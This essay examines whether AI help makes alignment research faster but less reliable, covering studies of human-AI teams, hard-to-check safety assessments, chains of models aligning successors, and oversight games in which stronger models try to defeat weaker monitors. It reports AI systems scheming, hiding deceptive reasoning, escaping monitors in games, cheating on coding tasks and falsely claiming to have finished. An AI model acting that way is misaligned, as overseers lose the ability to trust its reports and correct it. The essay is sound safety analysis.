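There is a simple argument that a human-and-AI team can't do worse than humans alone. Humans can ignore anything the AI produces, so even a useless AI leaves them no worse off, except for the time they spend reading its output.

This works for researchers who can tell good help from bad. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions by whether the human's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision are right. On a yes-or-no question, the benefit of the advice is then

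gain in accuracy = P(human wrong, final decision right) − P(human right, final decision wrong)

People sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one on an AI's advice, which Campagner and colleagues connect with automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. If people always recognised bad advice, they would never do this, and the advice could not make them less accurate.

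False confidence is another problem, because people can ignore an empty reassurance only if they notice it is empty. In the example of the company with the new method, all the staff were free to disregard the AI-written research.

Alignment researchers' freedom to ignore AI also doesn't improve the balance between alignment and capabilities, because they can't stop capabilities researchers from using it. Once capabilities researchers use AI, an alignment team that works without it falls further behind. An alignment team may therefore be right to use AI even if the balance is worse than it would be in a world without AI assistance.

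### Experiments on human-AI teams

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. Teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

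The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They point to an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks:

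| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would judge 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds correctly. People almost always chose the better answer for the birds. They chose badly for the reviews, but the AI was right so often that following it some of the time still raised their accuracy from 55% to 69%. People can therefore benefit from help that they judge poorly, as long as most of it is correct.

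Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI that classified or predicted things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, such as language models, and drew on almost entirely different studies, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average team ahead of about 70% of those people if scores follow a bell curve. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone, so the overall pattern was the same even with much more capable AI.

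Teams did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, but this finding was exploratory, and other features of the experiments might explain it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that teams benefit when people find out whether their answers were right and the AI explains its advice. Alignment researchers can find out whether they were right about small experiments, but not whether a method will work for a system that doesn't exist yet.

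In seven clinical cases, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which doctors could stop correcting an AI that was much better than they were, so the team lost the benefit of including them. But a team could still outperform both the doctors and the AI, even when the doctors trusted the AI too much, as long as the doctors and the AI tended to make different mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies similar reasoning to science, where an AI may add little independent information. It recommends deciding in advance when people and AI should make separate judgements before comparing them, and when a physical experiment should settle a disagreement.

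On average, people in these experiments did better with AI help than alone, which is encouraging for progress, although some studies found that AI help made them worse. The experiments provide much less evidence about reliability in alignment research, because each one required a way to score the results. Researchers can't run such experiments on tasks where nobody can tell whether an answer is right, so the data exclude the tasks that worry alignment researchers most.

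If a team scores lower than the AI alone, why should a company keep humans involved? According to the 2024 review, comparing teams with humans alone makes sense when safety rules out full automation, or when the AI doesn't share human values. Alignment research fits that description, since part of the humans' job is to find out whether the AI deserves trust. Keeping them involved could be reasonable even if it lowers the score somewhat, but it would make little sense if they had stopped correcting anything.

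### Whether checking is easier than producing

When research has no score, the team depends on people to review it. Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that people can do this because evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. If the same is true of alignment research, AI systems can produce most of it while humans concentrate on checking it.

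Leike's evidence from academic research is an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review, yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. That rate is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 63% of the time. The committees could also agree and be wrong, since reviewers may follow the same fashions or share a blind spot.

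Leike admits exceptions. Buyers can't tell whether a food supplement works, so the market fills with bad ones. A malicious AI could hide a flaw by manipulating the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If people are afraid to run a piece of code, rewriting it themselves may be easier than finding a trap in it. His rule is to mistrust the AI's work and discard whatever people can't rigorously evaluate. For example, people should throw out a program that relies on the AI's unexplained intuition that a number is prime, even though the intuition may be correct.

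How much progress a team makes under that rule depends on how much easier checking is. Let g be the hours a human needs to produce a sound piece of research, c the hours needed to check a piece of AI-made research, and q the share of AI-made research that is sound. Humans then spend c/q hours for each sound piece they get from the AI, so the team makes at least as much progress as humans alone if

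c/q ≤ g

If humans need 1,000 hours to write a paper and 12 hours to check an AI's paper, and one AI paper in ten is sound, they spend 120 hours per sound paper, which is about eight times faster than writing it themselves. But if checking takes 150 hours, they spend 1,500 hours per sound paper, so writing their own would be faster, even though checking a paper still takes far less time than writing one.

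This calculation assumes perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that reviewers pass all sound papers and catch 95% of flawed ones. If half of 1,000 human-written papers are sound, reviewers pass 500 sound papers and 25 flawed ones, so about 5% of the accepted papers are flawed. If only 100 of 1,000 AI-written papers are sound, the same reviewers pass 100 sound papers and 45 flawed ones, so 31% of the accepted papers are flawed. Because the AI can write so many papers, the team may still produce more sound research than humans alone, but a much larger share of its accepted papers would be flawed.

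John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects the checking itself to fail. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he says people who delegate alignment are like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and can't understand why this is impossible. He argues that people who know little about a subject can't tell an expert from a confident fraud, and can't improve by trial and error because they don't notice when something has gone wrong.

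As a crude example, Wentworth imagines someone asking a text-predicting model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed. A colleague looks inside the model and finds no deception, only a prediction of the words that usually follow such a question. The boss concludes that the answer is trustworthy, although it did not depend on whether the plan was good.

The same thing could happen to an AI company on a larger scale, as Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. The company asks the first AI systems that can greatly speed up research to work out how to align superintelligence. The systems produce what he calls "slop", which looks fine at first glance. The alignment team accepts it, and the company builds a superintelligence using a method that doesn't work. This can happen even if the AI isn't plotting against anyone. Asking the AI to criticise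 its own proposal may not help, because an argument that sounds good to these particular researchers is much easier to find than a real solution.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, guesses that his disagreement with Christiano comes mostly from how easy each thinks it is to verify a solution. Wentworth's dispute with Leike is similar, but it depends a lot on the kind of research. Leike's best examples are things that people can try out or watch, while Wentworth is thinking about a system that nobody can safely try out. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, human experts recognised two weak AI-written papers, but those experts had written their own papers on the same questions, so they were the kind of well-informed client that Wentworth recommends. He thinks people who hope to delegate alignment should learn as much as they can about aligning systems smarter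 than humans, and that even partial knowledge would help.

Leike has a good reply, at least on the comparison with humans. If alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, so humans working alone would face the same problem. Human researchers also write convincing papers that turn out to be wrong. To show that a human-and-AI team's conclusions would be less reliable than those of humans alone, a critic has to explain why people would miss more errors in AI-made research than in their own.

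### Errors in a safety assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) try to explain this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Like Griffin, they work at the AI Security Institute. They consider a company whose researchers use its current AI system to decide whether the next one is safe to deploy. The researchers produce an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The company needs this estimate to be both high and well calibrated. If it is well calibrated, about one in a hundred systems rated 99% will turn out to be scheming.

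Bowkis and colleagues assume that the current system isn't trying to sabotage the research. They also leave aside the possibility that the research finds no solution, because the company would then know it had failed. They are concerned with an assessment that looks right but is badly wrong.

Producing the assessment involves hard-to-check tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. A task without written criteria can still be easy to check. For example, people are very good at seeing whether a picture contains a bus. It is much harder to decide what a laboratory test of honesty implies about how a more capable system will behave in the world. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers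 may not get the chance to correct a mistake that large safely.

Humans working alone face these tasks too, so the comparison depends on five reasons for thinking that AI errors are harder to spot. The most general is that if developers train an AI by rewarding research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a human wouldn't. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The file name could reveal to the model that it is being tested, and a reviewer might never think to check the name.

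Copies of one model share the same training and weights, so a mistake made by one is likely to appear in the others, whereas human researchers would vary more. AI systems also produce a lot of work, which pressures reviewers to hurry and makes it harder to see how results depend on one another. Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might rest on concepts or arguments that no human can follow.

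The reasons based on the number of papers and on shared training are hard to dispute, because they describe how companies already use AI. The difference in seeking approval is one of degree, since human researchers also want to impress reviewers. The possibility of arguments beyond human understanding is more speculative. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research of equal difficulty. They do cite tests in which current systems produced misleading work. When given coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people easily catch many errors of this kind, so these figures are better evidence of how the AI systems behave than of how much reviewers miss.

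An assessment can go wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. Together, the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but much less so if all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory might be false.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper's results are twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. Ten independent papers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which brings the probability of scheming down to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the probability goes back to 50%. The overall probability is then

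0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about fifty times higher. One good test of the theory could bring it below 5%, which another hundred papers based on the same theory couldn't do.

Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They valued bundles of mortgages using data from years when house prices only rose, so they underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time.

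People could protect themselves by trusting AI-made research less. They know that some of it is bad, even if they don't know which parts, so they might treat a million AI papers as if they were a few thousand human ones. The team would then lose much of its speed but wouldn't become overconfident. This is a serious objection to the more alarming versions of the argument, and careful companies would probably behave this way to some extent. But marking down each paper doesn't help much when there are many of them. If the reviewer in the example treats each result as only 1.5 times as likely without scheming as with it, ten papers leave the probability of scheming at 1.7%, and twenty leave it at 0.03%. She would have to notice the assumption the papers share and discount that instead.

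Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others are harder to find, such as those that come from the AI systems' training, the habits of human reviewers or the field's usual methods. Shared assumptions can also start to matter suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. An AI could reduce the problem by picking out the few papers that matter most, but people would have to trust its choice.

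Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways of training AI to do hard-to-check tasks well. One is to train it on a related task that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it will have learned to predict the results of bad tests. To confirm that the skill has carried over, people would also have to be able to judge the new designs, which was the original difficulty. In 2022, Leike wrote that developers who depend on this approach instead of evaluating the AI's work are "flying blind".

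The alternative is scalable oversight, which involves splitting hard questions into smaller ones or having AI systems debate each other. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how far results from a deliberately misaligned small model apply to the company's next system. Splitting a question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Combining the answers is harder still. Debate, for instance, treats a claim as a chain of logical steps, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

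Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an AI could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture most of its findings. People would have time to check those studies properly and would have fewer results to combine. Researchers could test ideas like this on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, or on finished research projects that the AI hasn't seen. They could measure which kinds of help bring non-experts closest to the right answer.

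### Conditions for doing as well

Taken together, the arguments and experiments suggest four conditions under which a human-and-AI team should do at least as well as humans alone:

- the help is honest, or people can check it without trusting the AI
- human review keeps up with the amount of work
- the AI systems don't all share the same errors
- enough of the help goes to alignment.

AI must speed up alignment at least as much as capabilities to keep the balance that humans alone would have had. Leike thought automation would make this easier. Alignment research was short of skilled people in 2022. But once AI systems do the work, a company can move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever its alignment methods look inadequate, though it still has to choose to do so.

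The production of *AutoAnalysis* shows how hard it can be to meet the conditions about review and shared errors. AI agents screened 15,495 records, assessed 2,403 papers for inclusion and took the numbers from 420 of them. The human researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, as did a second AI from a different company. The second AI agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. Finding no mistakes in 30 papers is encouraging, but even if 5% of all the papers contained a mistake, a sample of 30 would include none of those papers about a fifth of the time.

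A machine-checked proof comes closest to meeting every condition. Suppose a team wants to prove that a program limiting a model's internet access does what its specification requires. The AI writes the proof, and a proof checker, a simple program that follows fixed rules, accepts or rejects it. Even if the AI is dishonest or fails a million times, it can't get a false proof accepted. Leike gave a theorem-proving AI as an example of a fairly safe system that would clearly be useful. People still have to make sure the specification covers everything they care about, because a valid proof doesn't protect against a route to the internet that the specification leaves out. They should also be careful about letting the same AI write the specification. Researchers can currently state only a small part of alignment as a theorem.

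Experiments on current models give less certain results but cover much more of the field. Suppose an AI finds a training method that makes a model flatter its users less. People can run the training again, test the model on questions the AI has never seen and read some of the conversations, so they can check most of the AI's claims themselves. They can't read everything, but they can concentrate on the few methods they intend to use. Shared errors are a bigger danger, especially if one AI invents the method, writes the test and grades the answers. If that AI has the wrong idea of what flattery is, the method, test and grades will all look fine. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a measure invented by AI will spread to all the research that uses the measure. If people write the tests themselves, the team will probably make much faster progress than humans alone and be about as reliable.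 The balance between alignment and capabilities is less secure, because an AI that can improve a flattery score can probably improve a coding score too.

Now suppose the team has to judge whether the same method will work on a much stronger model. Nobody can check the answer before that model exists. The AI may be honest and still wrong, and reviewers can only judge whether its argument is convincing, which its training may have rewarded. Human and AI researchers may also share the assumption that matters most, for example that the stronger model will learn in the same way as the weaker one. More research of the same kind does little to help. The team might well do worse than humans alone, who would have no better way to find the answer but would be less likely to be persuaded that they had found it.

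AI could still help with this kind of judgement if people asked it to list the assumptions behind a conclusion or to look for cases in which similar methods had failed. Researchers can test such judgements by giving a team the results for an old model and having it predict which alignment methods worked on a later one, using an AI trained before the later results came out. They could then compare the team's accuracy and confidence with those of people working without AI. A good record would be evidence that the team can be trusted with predictions across gaps of that size, but weaker evidence about the step from models that humans can understand to models that they can't.

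## Can each generation of AI help align the next?

Nobody can test an alignment method on a model far more capable than any that exists, but a company may be able to work up to such a model in small steps. It could align one model, use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and repeat. Many of the more hopeful plans for AI assistance work this way.

### The argument as an induction

The reasoning resembles mathematical induction. To prove that something is true of every whole number, a mathematician can prove it for the number 1, then prove that if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. The argument for alignment needs two similar claims:

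1. People can align the first AI system that is capable enough to help with alignment research.
2. An aligned system can help people align a system slightly more capable than itself.

If both are true, each aligned generation can be used to align the next, and people have to align AI without trustworthy AI help only at the start, when systems are weakest.

Christiano's version is iterated amplification, in which copies of the current AI assist the human overseer. He told 80,000 Hours that he hoped each step would preserve alignment. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains how the overseer could stay ahead of the system in training. Many copies together can do much more than one, and in each round developers train a single new system that is stronger than one old copy but weaker than the team. The team can therefore examine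 the new system's reasoning in detail. Because this takes a lot of work, the team does it at random and heavily penalises any deception it finds, to deter deception in the cases it doesn't check.

Pope and Belrose argue more generally that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, so the process "can continue indefinitely". *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical reply, quotes this phrase from their essay.

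In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer says a developer has "passed the buck" once AI agents do most of its research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This could happen before anyone announces it. If agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, a human who still has to approve their work can't really be checking it. Clymer thinks human researchers should aim to make this handover safe and leave most of the work on aligning superintelligence to their AI successors. Even in six months, successors working at ten times human speed could do about five years of work. They could also study the systems they were trying to align.

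### Aligning the first system

People have to align an AI system before they can trust its help with alignment. If aligning that first system is as hard as aligning a superintelligence, using it as a helper doesn't make the problem easier.

Christiano proposes starting with a weak system. The FAQ describes a hypothetical one that has learned from all of Wikipedia and can answer new questions about people and the physical world. Its developers limit how long it can think about each answer, so that it can't do anything dangerous without the overseer recognising the danger. Once they have trained it to be helpful and cautious, they use it to begin the process.

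*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that no such starting point exists. A system that could do enough of the hardest human thinking to matter would already be dangerous, and making it safe would take about as much hard thinking as it could save. The essay calls such problems "alignment-complete", meaning that solving any one of them would essentially solve alignment. It also dismisses the evidence from today's models, because its author always expected systems below human level to be able to oversee one another. Their success therefore reveals little about whether they could oversee a system above human level.

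One reader answered with the example of an AI that is superhuman only at proving theorems. It could settle mathematical questions that alignment researchers care about, and it would surely be easier to align than a system that is superhuman at everything. Another reader pointed out that people can review alignment research in less time than it takes to produce. The essay's author replied that a specialised system would help about as much as a randomly chosen mathematician, who can prove theorems but doesn't understand what the research is for.

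A later experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the readers on one point, that AI systems can contribute something to alignment before they are too dangerous to use. In it, an AI improved the alignment of a more capable model. But the experiment had a score to measure success, while the essay is about work that needs the hardest human judgement.

The first AI helper also has to meet a higher standard than an ordinary product. One reader of Clymer's plan noted that the AI must try hard on long, confusing tasks that nobody can easily check, in addition to not secretly plotting. Clymer agreed that developers need to show that it does try hard, and that it is as skilled as top human experts at every part of safety work.

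### Whether each step is as easy as the last

Induction fails if the step works for early generations but not for later ones. This could happen if the gaps between generations grow, though whether they grow depends on how they are measured. Suppose each model can handle tasks twice as long as the previous one could. The first step goes from one hour to two, and a later one goes from 40 hours to 80. The ratio is the same, but the difference is 40 times larger. If the older model can split an 80-hour project into two 40-hour parts and check each one separately, the later step may be no harder. But if the project contains a flaw that is visible only to someone who understands all of it, the older model may miss it.

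In December 2022, Christiano discussed a related worry with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They considered a system in which one AI, the planner, proposes plans and another, the supervisor, helps humans judge them. Alfour doubted that the supervisor could judge plans more complex and dangerous than any it had met in training. Christiano asked why the planner would improve in new situations when the supervisor did not. In his design, both are parts of the same network and see the same data, so whatever the planner learns is also available to the supervisor. This is a good reason to expect the two to improve together, but Christiano was working on cases where it fails, in which the planner uses something it knows about the world and the supervisor doesn't use that knowledge when it answers questions.

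The amount of alignment work could also grow faster than AI speeds it up. Suppose aligning the first generation takes four months. If each new generation needs three times as much alignment work as the last and makes researchers only twice as fast, aligning the fifth takes about 20 months. If the work doubles and the speed triples with each generation, aligning the fifth takes less than a month. Either could happen under this plan, because the safety tax and the productivity of AI researchers can change independently. The first case is especially bad if capabilities research speeds up as planned, because researchers then have less time to align each generation even though the work takes longer.

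Finally, each generation may pass on its mistakes. The FAQ describes a chain of assistants, each delegating to the next, in which the hundredth has a badly distorted idea of what the human wanted. This could happen even if every assistant means well. For example, a company asks a group of aligned agents to increase YouTube's revenue. Some decide that more views would help, and others, who don't know why views matter, raise the number by counting every view three times.

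An AI can also make mistakes without its character changing. A reader of Clymer's plan compared an AI to a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of a country's economy and ruins it. The musician's kindness was real, but it didn't provide the skills to run an economy.

Alfour also worried that an aligned AI might become part of a larger system that nobody could align. Christiano replied that this only postpones the problem, and "at some point the buck must stop". If a chain of AI systems ends in disaster, one of them must have made a decision that led there, and we can ask why its overseers approved it. That question is useful for testing predictions of failure at some unspecified later stage. It works less well for gradual failures, because many small distortions can add up to a large one without any single decision looking seriously wrong.

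### Yudkowsky's objection to Clymer's plan

In a comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could ever have good reason to trust an AI's views on alignment. He accepted that people can train an AI to solve problems when they can verify the solutions. When they can't, he expected training to produce an AI that exploits flaws in their judgement.

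As an example, he imagined that in 2020 Open Philanthropy had wanted an AI to say honestly whether the organization's expectation of advanced AI around 2050 came from groundless thinking and social conformity. Open Philanthropy could train the AI only on the organization's own writing. Whenever it held an essay contest to find its mistakes, the judges gave the prize to somebody who said the risk was even smaller than the organization thought. An AI trained on those judgements would learn to write reassuring essays. Another reader objected that Open Philanthropy's forecast was less wrong than this implied, but the example doesn't depend on that forecast.

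Clymer replied that people could start with a faithful simulation of a good researcher, and he proposed Yudkowsky himself, doing a small amount of work. An AI that simulates three months of Yudkowsky's work would build one that simulates six months, which would build one that simulates a year, and so on up to many decades. Each simulation would have to judge only a small change from the last. The simulations could also look for drift and correct it, perhaps by creating varied copies that would go wrong in different ways and notice one another's faults.

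Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train a system to simulate him without the system becoming dangerous, because a mind at that level begins to reflect on itself. Clymer accepted that this might well happen by default. He said that preventing it in the early simulations was most of the problem humans had to solve, and that later simulations could then prevent it in their successors. His reply therefore depends heavily on humans aligning the first system.

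Another comment compared the plan to a government in which people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer answered that the humans at the start would trust the systems at the end rather than control them (make them unable to do harm). Each system would be tested under control while it did short tasks, and would then be trusted to create a successor. That makes the plan more realistic, but misplaced trust in a single system could affect every later generation.

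Another reader objected that several people with three months each often can't do what one person could do in six, because some work has to happen in sequence. Clymer conceded that his example was inefficient and said he had chosen it because it was simple. He expects companies instead to train AI mostly on tasks with clear answers, then add some training on tasks that are hard to check. He would judge the resulting AI partly by how it responds to new evidence. If it changes its mind as sensibly as the most reasonable humans, and isn't deceiving its developers, he thinks its conclusions would be about as good as those humans would reach with much more time.

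This is a better answer than the simulations, because people can often recognise careful reasoning without knowing the right conclusion. For example, a patient can notice that a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis when a test comes back negative. But this answer only partly meets the objection, because the judges in Yudkowsky's example would also have to decide which changes of mind were sensible. An AI that became more alarmed after reading the evidence might have seemed unreasonable to them.

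Readers also asked what developers should do if they caught an early system reasoning deceptively. Training it to stop might only teach it to hide the reasoning, and developers might not be able to tell. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using another to check whether the deceptive reasoning was gone. He called this tricky and left the details for later work.

### How reliability compounds

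In a mathematical induction, the step works every time. An alignment method that works 95% of the time sounds reliable, but a long chain needs it to work at every generation. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

P(every step succeeds) = pⁿ

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

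If each step is harder than the last, the chance that all of them succeed falls faster. Suppose the first step succeeds 99% of the time, the next 98%, and so on down to 90% for the tenth. The chain then succeeds only 57% of the time.

The formula assumes that one failure ruins every later step. The chance of success is much higher if somebody can find and repair a failure before it spreads. Suppose each step goes wrong 5% of the time, but the developers catch and repair four in five failures. Only 1% of steps then do lasting damage, so the chance of getting through ten steps rises from 60% to 90%.

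Clymer compares a self-correcting chain to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. Christiano hopes that "corrigibility" works this way. A corrigible AI tries to help its overseers, is very cautious about whether it is really helping, and asks when it is unsure. The FAQ reports his intuition that a somewhat corrigible AI would want to become more so, since a cautious system looks for ways it might be going wrong. If he is right, later generations could be better aligned than earlier ones. He acknowledged that AI systems might be unable to learn corrigibility safely, or that corrigibility might not be self-correcting, and said that either would make him far more pessimistic about the whole plan. A large enough deviation might also never be corrected, just as a hard push sends the ball out of the bowl, because a system that doesn't want to be corrected has no reason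 to make its successor want it.

Shared errors can make the whole chain more likely to succeed. If ten steps each have an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. Suppose instead that every step depends on the same theory, which has a 95% chance of being true. All ten steps succeed if the theory is true, so the chance of success is 95%.

But shared errors make repair much less effective. Suppose each step goes wrong 5% of the time, and three AI systems then check it, each missing 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of failures, and the chance of getting through ten steps is about 99.6%. If they all miss the same failures, the chance is about 90%, the same as with one checker. Bowkis and colleagues' concern about errors that human reviewers don't notice also applies, because people can't repair failures they haven't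 found.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how likely such a chain is to succeed. They treated oversight as a game between a trusted model, the "Guard", and a usually stronger model, the "Houdini", that tries to defeat it. They ran four games with many pairs of language models:

- In Mafia, a party game, a group tries to identify the member who is secretly working against it.
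- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program for it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

The researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role, using Elo, the rating system from chess. If the Guard has rating E_G and the Houdini has rating E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

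p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points lower than their opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

Greater general ability helped overseers in some games more than in others. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors. Stronger attackers produced working backdoors more often, but they were no better at hiding them.

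Engels and colleagues modeled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step must succeed, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success. For a total gap of 400 general Elo points, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates were lower when the final system was stronger.

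Shorter steps don't always help, as putting invented numbers into their equations shows. Suppose the gap is 400 points, each point of general ability adds one point to both roles, and overseers and attackers of the same general ability are evenly matched. Covering the gap in one step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed 6% of the time. If overseers instead have a built-in advantage of 400 points, the chance of covering the whole gap is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Smaller steps are each safer, but more steps mean more chances to fail, so dividing the gap helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight, and only up to a point.

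These figures are far too low to rely on such a chain alone, but they don't estimate the chance that a real company would lose control. The researchers instructed the stronger model to try to win every time. If most new systems aren't trying to defeat their overseers, a weak overseer will do less harm. A company could also combine several methods and repair failures between steps. But the games leave out some dangers. The debaters never cooperate to fool the judge, the hidden faults are simpler than real ones, and playing an escaping AI is very different from actually escaping. The large difference between Debate and the other games is probably the most useful finding, since it suggests that the choice of oversight method matters a great deal.

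### EleutherAI's model of AI labour

An AI system may behave well in 95% of its tasks and badly in the rest, but a chain of separate steps treats each generation as either aligned or misaligned. In 2026, David Johnston of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model that accounts for such mixed behaviour by dividing the AI labour that goes into building future AI into two kinds. Cooperative labour tends to make future systems easier to oversee and correct. Uncooperative labour tends to make them harder to oversee and to produce successors that do the same.

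Uncooperative labour has two sources. Uncooperative AI can pass on its misbehaviour, for example when a new model inherits bad habits from an older one. Well-meaning humans or AI systems can also overlook something and produce a system that misbehaves. Humans and cooperative AI counter both by finding misbehaviour and fixing it.

Let q_u be the uncooperative share of AI labour and q_c the cooperative share, so that the two add up to 1. Let q_h be the amount of human labour divided by the amount of AI labour. The main equation is

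q_u′ = γ × (F_u/F − q_u)

F_u/F is the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour. The uncooperative share of existing labour rises when F_u/F is higher than it, and falls when F_u/F is lower. γ sets how quickly new labour replaces old. q_u′ is the change in the existing share, measured against growth in AI labour instead of calendar time.

New uncooperative labour is

F_u = (1 − O_fix) × (k_hu × q_h + k_cu × q_c + k_uu × q_u)

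The terms in the second bracket are leakage from human work, leakage from cooperative AI work, and uncooperative labour reproducing itself. O_fix is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, and the model removes the same fraction of new uncooperative labour. Total production, F, is q_h + q_c + k_uu × q_u, minus the work that developers destroy when they block misbehaviour.

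| Parameter | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| k_hu | leakage from human work | 0.062 |
| k_cu | leakage from cooperative AI work | 0.062 |
| a_AI/H | AI's productivity at finding problems relative to humans', for equal productivity at building AI | 1 |
| k_uu | how well uncooperative labour reproduces, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
| a_E/M | uncooperative labour's productivity at evading detection, relative to cooperative labour's at improving it | 2 |
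| O_fix today | fraction of misbehaviour found and fixed | about 0.28 |

Johnston estimates that human labour is currently worth five times as much as AI labour, and that 5% of AI labour is uncooperative. The second bracket is then 0.42, made up of 0.31 from human leakage, 0.06 from AI leakage and 0.05 from reproduction. Fixes reduce this to 0.30, out of total production of about 5.9. About 5% of new AI labour is therefore uncooperative, so the uncooperative share stays roughly the same.

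If AI labour grows until human labour is negligible, the bracket comes to 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. Fixes reduce this to 0.08, out of total production of about 1, so 8% of new labour is uncooperative and the uncooperative share rises. The equations imply that it would level off near 16% if detection stayed as good as it is today. But uncooperative labour also gets better at evading detection, so the fraction of misbehaviour that developers find falls from half to about a third. In EleutherAI's central result, the uncooperative share settles near 25%.

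This happens even though the central values make AI exactly as good as humans at avoiding leakage and finding problems. If humans did all the building, the equations imply that about 4.5% of the AI labour they produced would be uncooperative. The result is much worse with AI because AI labour in the model can become uncooperative and then reproduce, whereas human labour can make mistakes but never becomes uncooperative. A human-and-AI team could therefore do worse than humans alone even if the AI matched humans at every task.

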